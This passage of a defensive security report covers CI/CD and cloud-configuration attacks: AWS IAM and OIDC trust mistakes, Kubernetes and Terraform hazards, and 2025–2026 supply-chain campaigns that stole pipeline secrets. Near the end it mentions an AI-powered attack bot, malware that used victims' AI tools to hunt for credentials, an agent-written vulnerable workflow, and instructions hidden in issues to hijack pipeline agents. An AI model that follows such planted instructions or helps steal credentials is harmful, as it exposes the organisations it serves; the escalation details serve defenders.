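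Even with the safer trigger, the risk depends on where the job runs. GitHub's runners are fresh for each run, but a company may use its own machines, known as self-hosted runners, and may reuse them between runs and place them inside its network. A stranger's commands could then reach internal systems without any secret from GitHub, or leave behind a program that waits for a later job with better credentials. GitHub tells users of `pull_request_target` to keep self-hosted runners away from internal resources and not to reuse them between runs. The same precautions make sense for any workflow that runs code from outsiders. The only sign of this risk in the workflow file is the `runs-on` line, which doesn't show what the machine can reach.

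### Who wrote the title check

Houwing noticed the footer "Generated with Claude Code" on the change and concluded that an AI agent had apparently written the workflow. Snyk also estimated that the contribution came from Claude Code, but it doesn't explain why and may have relied on the same footer. Nx doesn't mention an AI author in its post-mortem or its advisory. The change is pull request 32458 in Nx's repository, and OSV's *MAL-2025-41443*, a second copy of the advisory, preserves the link to it.

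The footer is good evidence that someone used an agent for this change. It doesn't show what that person asked for, who chose `pull_request_target`, or how much anyone edited the result. If a developer had asked for that trigger by name, the agent would be less to blame.

In any case, the Nx team merged the workflow, and Strumpflohner says that all of Nx's pull requests require explicit approval from one or more code owners. By the measure used for the invoice service, the workflow granted a great deal of authority. Anyone with a GitHub account could now create branches in Nx's repository, run its publishing workflow and obtain a token for packages with millions of weekly installs. Yet neither a stored secret nor write access appeared in the file. A reviewer could see the trigger and the misplaced title in the changed lines, but would have had to look elsewhere for the token's default permissions,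 the manual trigger in `publish.yml` and the npm token's availability on every branch.

The Nx case doesn't show that a person would have written a safer file, because there is no human-written version to compare. The mistake was also already common. Houwing cites university researchers who found injection vulnerabilities in many open-source workflows in 2023, two years before the Nx attack. More recently, Datadog Security Labs found that 38 percent of organizations had at least one workflow that was vulnerable to script injection or had a dangerous trigger. That figure doesn't separate files written by people from files written by agents, so it can't be used to compare the two. Nx's permissive token default, manual trigger and repository-wide npm token also predated the title check.

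## How does an infrastructure change grant access to a cloud?

The credentials that malicious Nx versions collected in August 2025 included a GitHub token belonging to a developer at another company. Within 72 hours, an intruder had used it to gain full control of that company's AWS environment. The company's own configuration allowed the intruder's requests, so the intruder didn't have to bypass AWS's access checks. A few kinds of configuration edit, most of them one line long, can expose a cloud account in this way.

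### How AWS decides a request

When a program or person asks AWS to do something, AWS checks every policy that applies and refuses the request if any statement denies it, even if other policies allow it (AWS, 2025). If no statement denies the request, AWS still refuses it unless a statement allows it. Only the account's root user, its original owner login, starts with full access.

Suppose Maria tries to delete an invoice. No policy mentions deletion, so AWS refuses. If a colleague adds `s3:DeleteObject` to her policy, the same request succeeds. If the company also has a rule that denies deletions across all its accounts, the request fails again, and no edit to Maria's policy can change that. Company-wide rules like this one limit permissions but don't grant them. Permission boundaries do the same for a single user or role.

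Within one account, a policy that allows access is usually enough whether it is attached to the identity or the resource. Role trust policies are an exception, because they must themselves allow whoever is assuming the role.

If one statement in a policy grants too much access, the other statements don't limit that access unless they are denials. A pull request that only deletes lines can also grant access by removing a denial or a condition.

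### Wildcards

The invoice service's `s3:*` gave a program access to other people's data. In a deploy role, a wildcard can also let the pipeline build things that nobody planned:

```diff
- {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "cloudformation:UpdateStack", "Resource": "arn:aws:cloudformation:*:111122223333:stack/shop/*"}
+ {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "cloudformation:*", "Resource": "*"}
```

CloudFormation, AWS's own IaC tool, reads a template (a file that describes resources) and creates those resources as a group called a stack. Before the edit, the role can only update the shop's stack. Afterward, it can submit its own template or delete any stack in the account.

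Wildcards also cover actions and resources that don't exist yet. If AWS adds a CloudFormation action next year, or the company creates a payroll stack, the role can use it without another edit.

### Who may assume the role

With OIDC federation, the shop's workflow would no longer need its stored cloud key. The workflow file must contain `id-token: write` under `permissions` for GitHub to give the job a signed token that describes the run. The job sends this token to AWS, which checks the signature against GitHub's published keys, compares the token's contents with the role's trust policy, and returns temporary credentials.

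GitHub signs these tokens in the same way for all its ordinary customers, so the signature proves only that some workflow on GitHub made the request. The token's `sub` field, short for subject, names the repository and usually the branch. A condition on that field is what ties the role to one company:

```diff
- "StringEquals": {"token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-shop/shop:ref:refs/heads/main"}
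+ "StringLike": {"token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-shop/*"}
```

The first version accepts only runs on the shop's `main` branch. The second accepts runs on any branch of any repository in the organization. A value between the two, `repo:example-shop/shop:*`, accepts runs on any branch of the shop's repository. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* gives an example of each and recommends naming specific repositories or branches. But the web form for creating such a role makes the repository and branch optional, and leaving them empty produces the wildcards.

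The security company BoostSecurity warns that with the organization-wide version, any member who can write to even one repository can run a workflow that assumes the role. A workflow in an abandoned prototype with no branch protection rules can then assume the role just as one on the shop's `main` can. The edit doesn't change the role's permissions, so a reviewer who checks only those will find nothing new. In terms of triples, the edit gives a new set of identities every action and resource the role already had.

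If the condition is missing, anyone with a GitHub account can assume the role. Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) reports a search of public workflow files that turned up more than 500 role names from over 275 AWS accounts. The researchers tried to assume these roles from a workflow of their own and succeeded with several. One belonged to the British government's Government Digital Service (GDS), although its Terraform code did contain the condition. In outline, with the shop's names in place of the real ones and `github` for the long address in each field name, the code looked like this:

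```hcl
Condition = {
  StringEquals = {"github:sub" = "repo:example-shop/shop:ref:refs/heads/main"}
  StringEquals = {"github:aud" = "sts.amazonaws.com"}
}
```

The second condition checks which service the token is meant for. Both entries have the name `StringEquals`, and when a name occurs twice in such a block, Terraform keeps only the last entry. The policy that reached AWS therefore didn't check the repository. The fix was to put both checks under one `StringEquals`. A reviewer could easily have approved the original, because the right repository and branch appear in the text. The plan would have been a better place to look, because it prints the policy as Terraform computed it.

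The role could read and overwrite every repository that GDS kept in CodeCommit, AWS's code storage service, because its permissions applied to the resource `*`. These repositories were backups, so an attacker could not have changed government websites immediately, but GDS acknowledged that restoring from a tampered backup might have changed them. GDS fixed the policy within 26 hours of the report and found no sign in its logs that anyone else had used the role.

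Since June 2025, AWS has refused to create a role for GitHub if its trust policy lacks the `sub` condition or sets it only to a wildcard. It still accepts the organization-wide pattern. According to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, existing roles aren't checked until somebody edits their trust policy, so an older role with either flaw can remain in place indefinitely.

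Even an exact match on the subject had a gap, because it relied on names. If a company gave up its GitHub name and a stranger registered it, the stranger's workflows could produce the same subject. GitHub (2026) closed this gap for repositories created after 15 July 2026 by adding permanent IDs to the subject. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them. AWS (2026) also now lets trust policies check more GitHub-specific fields in the token, so the policies can be stricter.

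### Creating roles and passing them on

A pipeline that sets up a new service often has to create a role for it. If its policy doesn't allow that, the deployment fails, and the obvious remedy is to add the missing actions:

```diff
- {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": ["ec2:RunInstances"], "Resource": "*"}
+ {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": ["ec2:RunInstances", "iam:CreateRole", "iam:AttachRolePolicy"], "Resource": "*"}
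```

The first action starts servers. The two new ones let the pipeline create a role and attach any existing policy to it, including `AdministratorAccess`, a ready-made AWS policy that allows every action on every resource. Whoever creates a role also writes its trust policy, so they can give themselves permission to use the role. Adding these two actions can therefore give the pipeline control of the whole account.

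An identity can also get hold of a stronger role that already exists. Many AWS services need a role to work with. A server, for instance, can carry a role whose temporary credentials are available to any program running on it. The person who sets up the server chooses that role, and needs a permission called `iam:PassRole` to do so:

```diff
- {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "iam:PassRole", "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/shop-web"}
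+ {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "iam:PassRole", "Resource": "*"}
```

Before the edit, the pipeline can start servers with only the web server's role; afterward, it can give them any role in the account that servers can use. If one of those roles has administrator rights, someone who controls the pipeline can start a server with it and read the role's credentials from inside the server. The edit is harmless in an account with no such role, so the access it grants depends on roles defined elsewhere, perhaps in another repository.

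AWS points out that passing a role leaves no log entry of its own. An investigator has to find the entry for the server or other resource that received the role.

These are two of many routes. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogs 65 permissions and combinations of permissions that let an AWS identity gain more access than it was given. Even combined, the open-source scanners that Datadog evaluated missed 27 of them, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a policy edit is safe. However, several of the paths are close variants of one another, and each works only if particular resources exist in the account.

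### Open buckets and open ports

Some edits skip roles altogether and admit the public. The policy on the shop's invoice bucket named Maria and required a second factor:

```diff
- "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/maria"},
+ "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
- "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-invoices/*",
- "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent": "true"}}
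+ "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-invoices/*"
```

After the edit, anyone on the internet can read an invoice without signing in, unless AWS's block on public access is on for the bucket or the account. Both parts of the edit are needed, because with the condition still in place AWS would refuse an anonymous visitor, who has no second factor.

A firewall rule works differently, because it controls which computers can connect rather than what they may do. This one, in Terraform, covers the usual port of a PostgreSQL database:

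```diff
  from_port = 5432
- cidr_ipv4 = "10.0.0.0/16"
+ cidr_ipv4 = "0.0.0.0/0"
```

The old value is a range of private addresses inside the company's network, and the new one means every address on the internet. Outsiders still need a password or a flaw in the database software to get into the database. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) lists permissive firewall rules and unpatched software among the weaknesses that attackers exploited in the second half of 2025. It recommends a company-wide policy that rejects rules open to `0.0.0.0/0`. Misconfiguration of all kinds accounted for 21 percent of the break-ins to Google Cloud customers covered in the report, down from 29.4 percent in the first half of the year.

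### Kubernetes: cluster-admin and the privileged container

A Kubernetes cluster has permissions separate from those of the cloud it runs in. Programs in the cluster act under service accounts, and a binding gives an account the permissions in a role. The standard permission system has no deny rules, so an account may do whatever any of its bindings allows. The built-in role `cluster-admin` allows every action.

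```diff
  kind: ClusterRoleBinding
  roleRef: {kind: ClusterRole, name: cluster-admin}
  subjects:
    - {kind: Group, name: platform-admins}
+   - {kind: ServiceAccount, name: shop, namespace: default}
```

The new line names only the shop's account. The role that the account receives is three lines further up, and if the list of subjects is long, the pull request may not show it. After the edit, anyone who can run commands inside the shop's program can use its account to read every secret in the cluster and change or delete every other program.

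Kubernetes normally blocks someone from granting a role with more permissions than they have. But the deployment tool often submits the merged file under its own identity, so Kubernetes checks the tool's permissions, not those of the pull request's author. A tool with administrator rights, which Argo CD has by default, passes this check even if the author has no rights in the cluster.

The other edit concerns the wall between a container and the machine it runs on, which Kubernetes calls a node:

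```diff
  - name: web
    image: example/shop:2.4
+   securityContext: {privileged: true}
```

Containers on a node share its operating system kernel, which normally keeps each one from accessing the node's disks and devices or other containers. Some networking and monitoring tools need to run in privileged containers, which lift most of these restrictions. If a web shop runs in a privileged container, an attacker who exploits a bug in the checkout page may gain control of the node and the credentials of whatever else runs there. Google Cloud advises restricting privileged containers, and the more managed version of its Kubernetes service doesn't allow them.

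### What Terraform adds

All these edits can reach the cloud through Terraform, which brings three hazards of its own.

Reviewers rely on the plan to tell them what an edit will do before they merge it, but producing a plan can itself run commands. Terraform files may contain data sources, blocks that look something up instead of creating it, and Terraform usually reads them while planning. One official data source gets its answer by running a program:

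```hcl
data "external" "region" {
  program = ["./scripts/region.sh"]
}
```

Mercari's *Terraform CI code execution restrictions* (2022) explains that the command has already run by the time the plan is finished. If the pipeline plans every pull request automatically, anyone who opens one can run any script with the pipeline's credentials before someone reviews or merges the change. This is a form of poisoned pipeline execution that uses a Terraform file instead of a build script.

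HashiCorp doesn't treat this as a flaw. *Terraform Allows Arbitrary File Write During Init Operation* (2023), a HashiCorp notice about a different bug, explains that Terraform treats the files it plans and applies as trusted and isn't meant to defend against malicious ones. HashiCorp's *Security model* applies this to its hosted service, where permission to plan is equivalent, for security purposes, to permission to write. Planning and applying both run with access to the same variables and state.

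Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform in response to pull requests, also plans automatically by default. It reads its own settings file from the pull request's branch, so if administrators allow custom commands in that file, whoever submits the change can supply those too. A company can reduce the risk by planning under a read-only role. A malicious script then can't delete servers, but it can still steal whatever the role can read, including the state, which planning requires.

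The second hazard is Terraform's state, which holds the attributes of each resource. For a database, these can include the initial password. HashiCorp's *Sensitive Data in State* confirms that a state file on a local disk is plain text, and that whether a remote one is encrypted depends on where the team stores it. Marking a value `sensitive = true` hides it in Terraform's normal output, but Terraform still stores it in the state and in saved plan files.

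Terraform has been able to keep such values out of both places only since version 1.11, according to HashiCorp's *Ephemeral values in Terraform*. Whoever writes the file has to use the feature for each secret, and the provider has to support it. Older copies of the state still contain the password, so the team also has to change it.

Third, Terraform sometimes can't make a change to an existing resource and replaces the resource instead. This edit looks like an improvement in security:

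```diff
  resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
-   storage_encrypted = false
+   storage_encrypted = true
```

AWS can't turn on encryption for an existing database of this type, so Terraform plans to destroy the orders database and create an encrypted one, which will be empty. The plan marks the encryption line with "forces replacement" and counts one resource to add and one to destroy, whereas changing the server size from `t3.small` to `t3.large` counted as one to change. The edited file doesn't show which changes will replace a resource. The `deletion_protection` setting stops AWS from deleting the database, and `prevent_destroy` makes Terraform reject the plan, but only if someone has already added them.

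### From a developer's token to an administrator role

Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated the company that lost its AWS environment after the Nx theft. The *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes the case without naming the company and attributes most of the intrusion to a group it calls UNC6426.

The malware reached the company through the Nx extension in an employee's code editor and stole the employee's GitHub personal access token, a long-lived credential that lets whoever holds it act on the owner's behalf. Later that day, somebody used the token to enter the company's GitHub organization.

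Two days later UNC6426 explored the organization with Nordstream, a tool that extracts secrets by deploying malicious workflows, and obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account, an account meant for programs. UNC6426 then used that account and the same tool to run a job that requested an OIDC token, and exchanged the token for temporary credentials to a role called `Github-Actions-CloudFormation`. The company used federation, so there may have been no AWS key to steal, but UNC6426 only needed to run a job that could pass the trust policy.

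The role existed to deploy CloudFormation templates, and UNC6426 used it to deploy one that only created a new role and attached `AdministratorAccess` to it. According to AWS, anyone who submits a template that creates roles must acknowledge this with a setting such as `CAPABILITY_NAMED_IAM`, or CloudFormation returns an error. The setting protects people who deploy a template without reading it closely, but UNC6426 knew what the template contained and supplied the acknowledgment.

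With the administrator role, the group read files in the company's S3 buckets, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company noticed three days after the first compromise and quickly removed the group, but the group had already finished.

Google Cloud describes the deploy role as overly permissive without publishing the company's policy files, so some of the lines behind the intrusion have to be inferred from what UNC6426 was able to do:

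| Step | Configuration that made it possible | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the developer's token | A `postinstall` script in the Nx package | Reported |
| Take credentials from the pipeline | A secret that a newly added workflow could use | Inferred |
| Assume the deploy role | `id-token: write` in the intruder's workflow, and a `sub` condition that matched its run | Inferred |
| Submit a new template | `cloudformation:CreateStack` on the deploy role | Inferred from the new stack |
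| Create the administrator role | Standing permission to create roles and attach policies | Reported, without the exact lines |
| Gain full access | `arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AdministratorAccess` in the template | Reported |

The trust policy is the most uncertain entry. It may have accepted any branch, any repository in the organization, or only `main`, if the service account could write to `main`. In that last case, a stricter condition would not have prevented the access, because the weakness was in the branch's protection.

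The permission to create roles is a firmer explanation. AWS's *CloudFormation service role* explains that, by default, CloudFormation acts with the permissions of whoever submits the template. Unless the company had set up a separate role for CloudFormation, the deploy role itself must have been able to create roles and attach policies. Google Cloud concludes that removing this standing permission would have blocked or considerably delayed the intruders. Explicitly denying the same actions in a company-wide policy should also have worked, since a denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere.

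Google Cloud also suggests letting a pipeline update existing stacks but not create new ones. This protects less than it seems to, because anyone who can update a stack that has its own service role works with that role's permissions, even without the right to pass the role. If the service role has enough permissions, a pipeline limited to updates could still add an administrator role to the shop's existing template.

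UNC6426 doesn't appear to have needed anyone to approve a pull request. It used permissions that someone had given the deploy role earlier, probably to get a deployment working. The case is therefore good evidence of the damage an over-broad role can allow, but we can learn little from it about whether a reviewer would have caught the edit that granted those permissions.

### The same pattern inside a cluster

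The report's Kubernetes case also began on a laptop. Google attributes it, with moderate confidence, to the North Korean group UNC4899, which targeted a cryptocurrency organization in 2025. A developer downloaded an archive that was supposedly part of an open-source collaboration, moved it to a work computer and opened it in an AI-assisted code editor. Malicious code in the archive gave the group access to the computer and, from there, to the organization's Google Cloud environment.

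The group edited Kubernetes Deployment configurations so that each new copy of a program would download a backdoor as it started. Kubernetes' controllers would reinstall the backdoor whenever they replaced a copy. The group also changed the organization's CI/CD resources so that they printed service account tokens in the logs. One token belonged to a highly privileged pipeline account.

The attackers used that token to get into a networking component that ran in privileged mode, then escaped its container. Google's analysts think the attackers may not have needed a kernel flaw, because administrator rights over the cluster gave them much the same access. The attackers then found a database password stored in a program's environment variables, reset the passwords and second authentication factors of several valuable customer accounts, and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

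## How have attackers used pipeline files?

The two groups in Google Cloud's report each worked their way into a single organization. Other attackers use a script and a list of stolen GitHub tokens to steal from thousands of repositories at once. Attackers were already doing this on a smaller scale in 2023, with hundreds of commits that imitated Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating packages. CNCF TAG Security's *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in a catalog of supply chain attacks, records that the commits added a workflow that stole the repository's secrets. The attackers pushed some of them with maintainers' stolen access tokens, which bypassed two-factor authentication.

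### One action in 23,000 repositories

The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a pull request changes, so a workflow can, for example, skip tests for unchanged parts of the product. FortiGuard Labs' *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* reports that more than 23,000 repositories used it. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066* reports that on 14 March 2025 an attacker pointed the action's version tags, v1 through v45.0.7, at one malicious commit. Any workflow that named one of those tags then ran the attacker's code.

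The attacker's code took credentials from the runner process and wrote them into the build log, according to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025). Anyone can read the build logs of a public repository, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive the secrets. An alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), lists access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets.

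Most of the 23,000 repositories probably leaked no secrets. A repository was at risk only if its workflow ran while the tags pointed to the malicious commit and the job had access to secrets. lil-business-blog's *The tj-actions/changed-files Supply Chain Attack* relays a count of 218 repositories with confirmed leaks, just under 1 percent of those using the action. The site isn't a first-hand source, so the count is a rough indication at best.

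The same site traces the attack back to November 2024, when someone stole a token from a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds errors in Java code. By its account, that token gave access to another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, and credentials stolen there gave access to tj-actions. CISA says only that the reviewdog compromise may have enabled the attack on tj-actions.

### Workflows planted with stolen tokens

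On 2 September 2025, a commit titled "Add Github Actions Security workflow" appeared in FastUUID, a Python package, under its maintainer's account. The workflow ran as soon as it was pushed and sent the project's publishing token for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, to an outside server. GitGuardian (2025), a company that detects leaked secrets, found the commit three days later and searched its records of GitHub activity for similar ones. It found that the campaign, which it named GhostAction, had affected 817 repositories belonging to 327 users and stolen 3,325 secrets.

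The attacker had first read each project's genuine workflows, which have to include the names of the secrets they use, and had put those names into the file planted in that repository. The most common secrets were GitHub tokens, npm tokens and credentials for DockerHub, a registry of container images. When GitGuardian contacted the affected developers, some confirmed that attackers were already using their AWS keys and database credentials.

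The damage to package registries was smaller. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) confirms that the attackers obtained some publishing tokens, but PyPI found no sign that they had used any on its registry. PyPI can check its own records, so this is better evidence than a security vendor's estimate. PyPI was lucky with the timing, though, because GitGuardian's email about the wider campaign landed in a spam folder on 5 September and staff didn't find it until 10 September.

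GhostAction's operator had to add the workflow to each repository, but the Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm later that month, spread without an operator. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. It used npm tokens to publish infected versions of the developer's other packages, and GitHub tokens to plant a workflow that sent the repository's secrets to an outside address. Public alerts put the number of infected packages at more than 500, but that figure doesn't measure how many repositories had a planted workflow. A second version, released in November 2025, registered infected machines as self-hosted runners and planted a workflow that let the attacker send them commands.

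### An AI-powered bot and a poisoned scanner

In early 2026, a campaign called hackerbot-claw attacked workflows that had the kind of flaw that had exposed Nx, so it didn't need a stolen token to start. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) describes the campaign as AI-powered and cites the security company StepSecurity's finding that the attacker ran its own code in more than half of the targeted repositories. One target belonged to Datadog, whose existing controls stopped the attack.

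The bot targeted only a handful of repositories, so "more than half" is a small number, but one of them was Trivy, a popular tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua Security later described the much larger attack on Trivy in March as a continuation of that break-in. The company had not replaced all its credentials at the same time after the first attack.

Like the attack on tj-actions, the March attack used movable tags. Many teams run the security scanner Trivy in their pipelines through an action, and CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* found that 76 of the action's 77 release tags pointed to a version with a credential stealer. The stealer ran before the real scanner, so the workflow appeared to finish normally and the pull request showed a passing check even though the pipeline's secrets had been stolen.

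The identity company Okta says TeamPCP, the group behind this attack, is after money. About four days after the Trivy breach, two actions from the security company Checkmarx contained the same stealer. The cloud security company Sysdig, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), inferred that TeamPCP had used credentials stolen through Trivy. One of the group's targets was Checkmarx's KICS, which scans IaC files for mistakes. TeamPCP also published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models. Sophos reports that in May the group copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories through a poisoned editor extension.

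### Sixteen commits a minute

On 18 May 2026 a campaign called Megalodon pushed 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories within six hours. The Hacker News' *Megalodon GitHub Attack Targets 5,561 Repos with Malicious CI/CD Workflows* (2026) reports that the attacker used throwaway accounts and forged author names such as `build-bot` and `ci-bot`. The commits would have looked like routine automation to a maintainer glancing through the history. The planted workflows collected pipeline secrets, cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to servers) and OIDC tokens.

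In July, according to Robert (2026), an attacker poisoned workflow files to use the free machines that GitHub supplies for running workflows, rather than to steal secrets. The poisoned files turned the projects' repositories into a distributed scanner for vulnerable web servers. The projects' own code was clean, so people who installed their packages were safe.

GhostAction returned at the end of August 2026. Between 31 August and 30 September, GitGuardian counted 772 public repositories, owned by 373 users and organizations, with workflows that targeted 2,577 secrets. The campaign then grew sharply. By 9 October, the security company Socket had found more than 500 accounts that had committed the malicious workflow since 7 October, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026).

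From one of those accounts, belonging to Takashi Kitao, who wrote the game engine Pyxel, the attacker pushed the workflow to 27 repositories. Eight hours later, the attacker used another, Henry Wu's, to push it to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. One of these was athenadriver, an Uber project that Wu had originally written and could still change. Even repositories that had been inactive for a decade received the file, according to *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026). The attacker apparently targeted every repository the accounts could change, regardless of its value, and old write access that nobody had removed increased the number.

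The new workflow, often called "Security Audit", also searched each repository's files and entire history for credentials, so it could find keys that developers had committed by mistake and deleted years earlier. Poireault reports that the workflow ran in affected repositories, but that Socket had not seen any resulting malicious packages on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust package registry.

In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) tracked a separate, concurrent campaign from 15 September and recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The attacker's tool created a new branch in each repository and added a workflow that ran on the push. The workflow printed the secrets to its own log in an encoded form, because GitHub hides secrets in logs only when their exact text appears. The tool then downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later.

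The planted file set `permissions: {}`, which removes every permission from the job's GitHub token. The setting restricts only that token, so it did not protect the stored secrets the attacker wanted. A reviewer or scanner that judges a workflow by its `permissions` line would rate this one as very safe.

Gheist mostly failed in public repositories. Since July GitHub has held suspicious runs there until a collaborator approves them, and every public run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval. The hold doesn't cover private repositories or companies' own GitHub servers, where the workflow did run. In some organizations, workflows on the planted branches assumed AWS roles. In at least one, somebody used its cloud credentials a few hours later to list the secrets stored in AWS.

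### wfx-loot

The largest of these campaigns by number of repositories probed began on 10 November 2026. The security company Aikido named it wfx-loot, after the attacker's own labels. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* explains that the attacker had valid tokens for real developer and bot accounts and didn't exploit a bug in GitHub. To test each token, the attacker first opened a pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes" in every repository the token could write to. The pull request did no harm, and it didn't matter whether anyone merged it.

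In some of these repositories, the attacker then pushed a shell script of about 1,500 lines directly to a branch. After the script ran, the attacker reverted the change and deleted the workflow run and its logs, usually within a minute. Often the only trace was a gap in the workflow's run numbers.

The script took the pipeline's secrets and cloud credentials, as well as tokens for AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, to keep access, the script also created long-lived AWS keys and rewrote a role's trust policy to accept any AWS account. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, it added credentials that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in. Replacing every stolen secret leaves the altered trust policy and the Azure credentials in place, so someone has to find and remove them in each cloud account.

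Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories with a test pull request. Of those pull requests, 10,431 were in repositories that the account could access only as a collaborator or member. *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) also reports that SafeDep, another security company, counted 8,093 repositories that had received malicious commits by the early morning of 12 November. The stealer ran in at least 1,835 repositories, according to the later of Aikido's two figures, as reported in *wfx-loot* (Bailey, 2026).

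So the stealer ran in about 3 percent of the repositories the attacker probed. In most of the others, the attacker pushed nothing more, or the stealer was blocked by the repository's settings or the account's permissions. The 1,835 figure is a minimum, because the researchers could see only public repositories and the script also had settings for private ones.

It is still unclear how the attacker got the tokens. StepSecurity found 173 test pull requests that came through the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company, so the attacker had tokens issued to that app. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io, and the attacker used other credentials for most of the activity.

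### Which numbers can be added together

The autumn reports make it easy to count one attack twice. Poireault's article, published on 9 November with a headline about tens of thousands of repositories, describes the GhostAction wave of early October, not wfx-loot, which began on 10 November. Socket's report on the GhostAction wave is titled *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos, Expanding Beyond CI/CD Secrets* (2026), but articles citing Socket give tens of thousands. The higher figure is the number of repositories where the workflow was found, and nobody has published how many of them lost secrets.

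GhostAction and wfx-loot are probably the work of different attackers, according to Aikido, and the difference in methods supports this. GhostAction adds a new workflow and leaves it in place, while wfx-loot mostly altered existing workflows and then hid the evidence. McCarthy and Ramati likewise treat Gheist as distinct from GhostAction.

The victims overlap, however. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker injected the stealer into the workflow GhostAction had left behind. Accounts that GhostAction had hit in October were also much more likely to appear in wfx-loot, and 57 accounts from Gheist's first phase had been victims of Megalodon. We can count these as separate campaigns, but adding up their repositories or accounts would count some victims more than once.

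| Campaign | What the attacker changed | Repositories reached | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Tags of a shared action | Over 23,000 used it | About 218 repositories, from a weak source |
| GhostAction, September 2025 | New workflow file | 817 | 3,325 secrets |
| Trivy, March 2026 | 76 tags of a shared action | No reliable count | Credentials, some apparently reused within days |
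| Megalodon, May 2026 | Workflow files | 5,561 | No reliable count |
| Gheist, from September 2026 | New workflow on a new branch | Over 13,500 planted branches | Some private repositories |
| GhostAction, from 7 October 2026 | New workflow file | Tens of thousands | No reliable count |
| wfx-loot, November 2026 | Mostly existing workflows | 61,764 probed, 8,093 altered | Stealer ran in at least 1,835 |

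Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and have a reason to publish large numbers. The figures are also based on searches of public repositories, which miss private repositories and deleted evidence, so they could be too high or too low. The attack method is better established than the totals. GitHub describes the same pattern from its own investigations, in which an attacker obtains a user's personal access token and adds a malicious workflow to the repositories the user can reach.

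### Stolen access and a fast pipeline

In most of these campaigns, the attacker started with a valid credential. A developer's token by itself lets a thief read and change code. The thief can also use a workflow to reach secrets that the developer may never have seen, such as the cloud key and the publishing token. Some of those secrets give access to more repositories. McCarthy and Ramati traced some of Gheist's tokens to the Trivy compromise six months earlier, and others to malware that steals passwords from personal computers.

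Code review was unlikely to stop any of these attacks. When attackers moved the tags of tj-actions and Trivy, the victims had no pull request to review. GhostAction's commits went directly to the default branch under a trusted name. A rule requiring approval for changes to that branch could have blocked them, but such a rule usually doesn't cover new branches, and Gheist ran its workflow from one. The wfx-loot script forged passing status checks to get past branch protection. Even a maintainer who read every commit within an hour would have been too late to prevent the theft, and in the case of wfx-loot the file would already have looked normal again.

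Rules that check only file paths, such as an alarm on changes to `.github/workflows`, would have missed some copies of the stealer in these campaigns. Of the 8,093 altered repositories that SafeDep counted, 7,309 had the stealer in an existing workflow. Another 771 had it in an npm installation script listed in `package.json`, where it could also run on the computer of any developer who installed the packages. StepSecurity found more copies in shell scripts that the pipeline already ran, such as `update.sh`. Putting malicious code in a script that the pipeline runs, rather than in the workflow file, is the indirect form of poisoned pipeline execution.

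hackerbot-claw is different because its targets could have prevented it by fixing their own workflow files. Similar flaws exist at the 38 percent of organizations that Datadog Security Labs found open to script injection or dangerous triggers. The same research found that 71 percent never pin any action to a full commit SHA, which leaves them exposed to a moved tag.

The 38 percent is the share of organizations with at least one flawed workflow file, so it doesn't measure how common such files are or how many of them an attacker could use to reach a valuable secret. It also doesn't measure exposure to GhostAction or wfx-loot, because an organization with no flawed workflows can still lose its secrets if somebody steals a developer's token. Datadog sells a product that detects these flaws, but the figure is plausible given how quickly an attacker found the flaw at Nx.

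### Where AI agents took part

Hackerbot-claw is the only campaign described here that researchers attribute to an AI-powered attacker. It may also have helped make the Trivy compromise possible. The Nx malware tried to use victims' AI tools to search for credentials, and an AI agent had apparently written the vulnerable workflow at Nx. An outsider can also attack a pipeline through an agent working inside it, by hiding instructions for the agent in an issue or a pull request.

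The published accounts of tj-actions, GhostAction, Megalodon, Gheist and wfx-loot describe scripts and stolen credentials, and don't attribute the attacks to AI agents. A simple script with a token can push the same file to 318 repositories in 16 minutes, so the attackers' speed isn't evidence that an AI was involved.

For teams that use coding agents, the tokens matter more than who wrote the attack. An agent that opens pull requests needs a credential with write access to the repository, and StepSecurity found that the wfx-loot attacker controlled both bot accounts and people's accounts. If an agent's token can reach every repository in a company, whoever steals it can do in a few minutes what the attacker did with Henry Wu's account.

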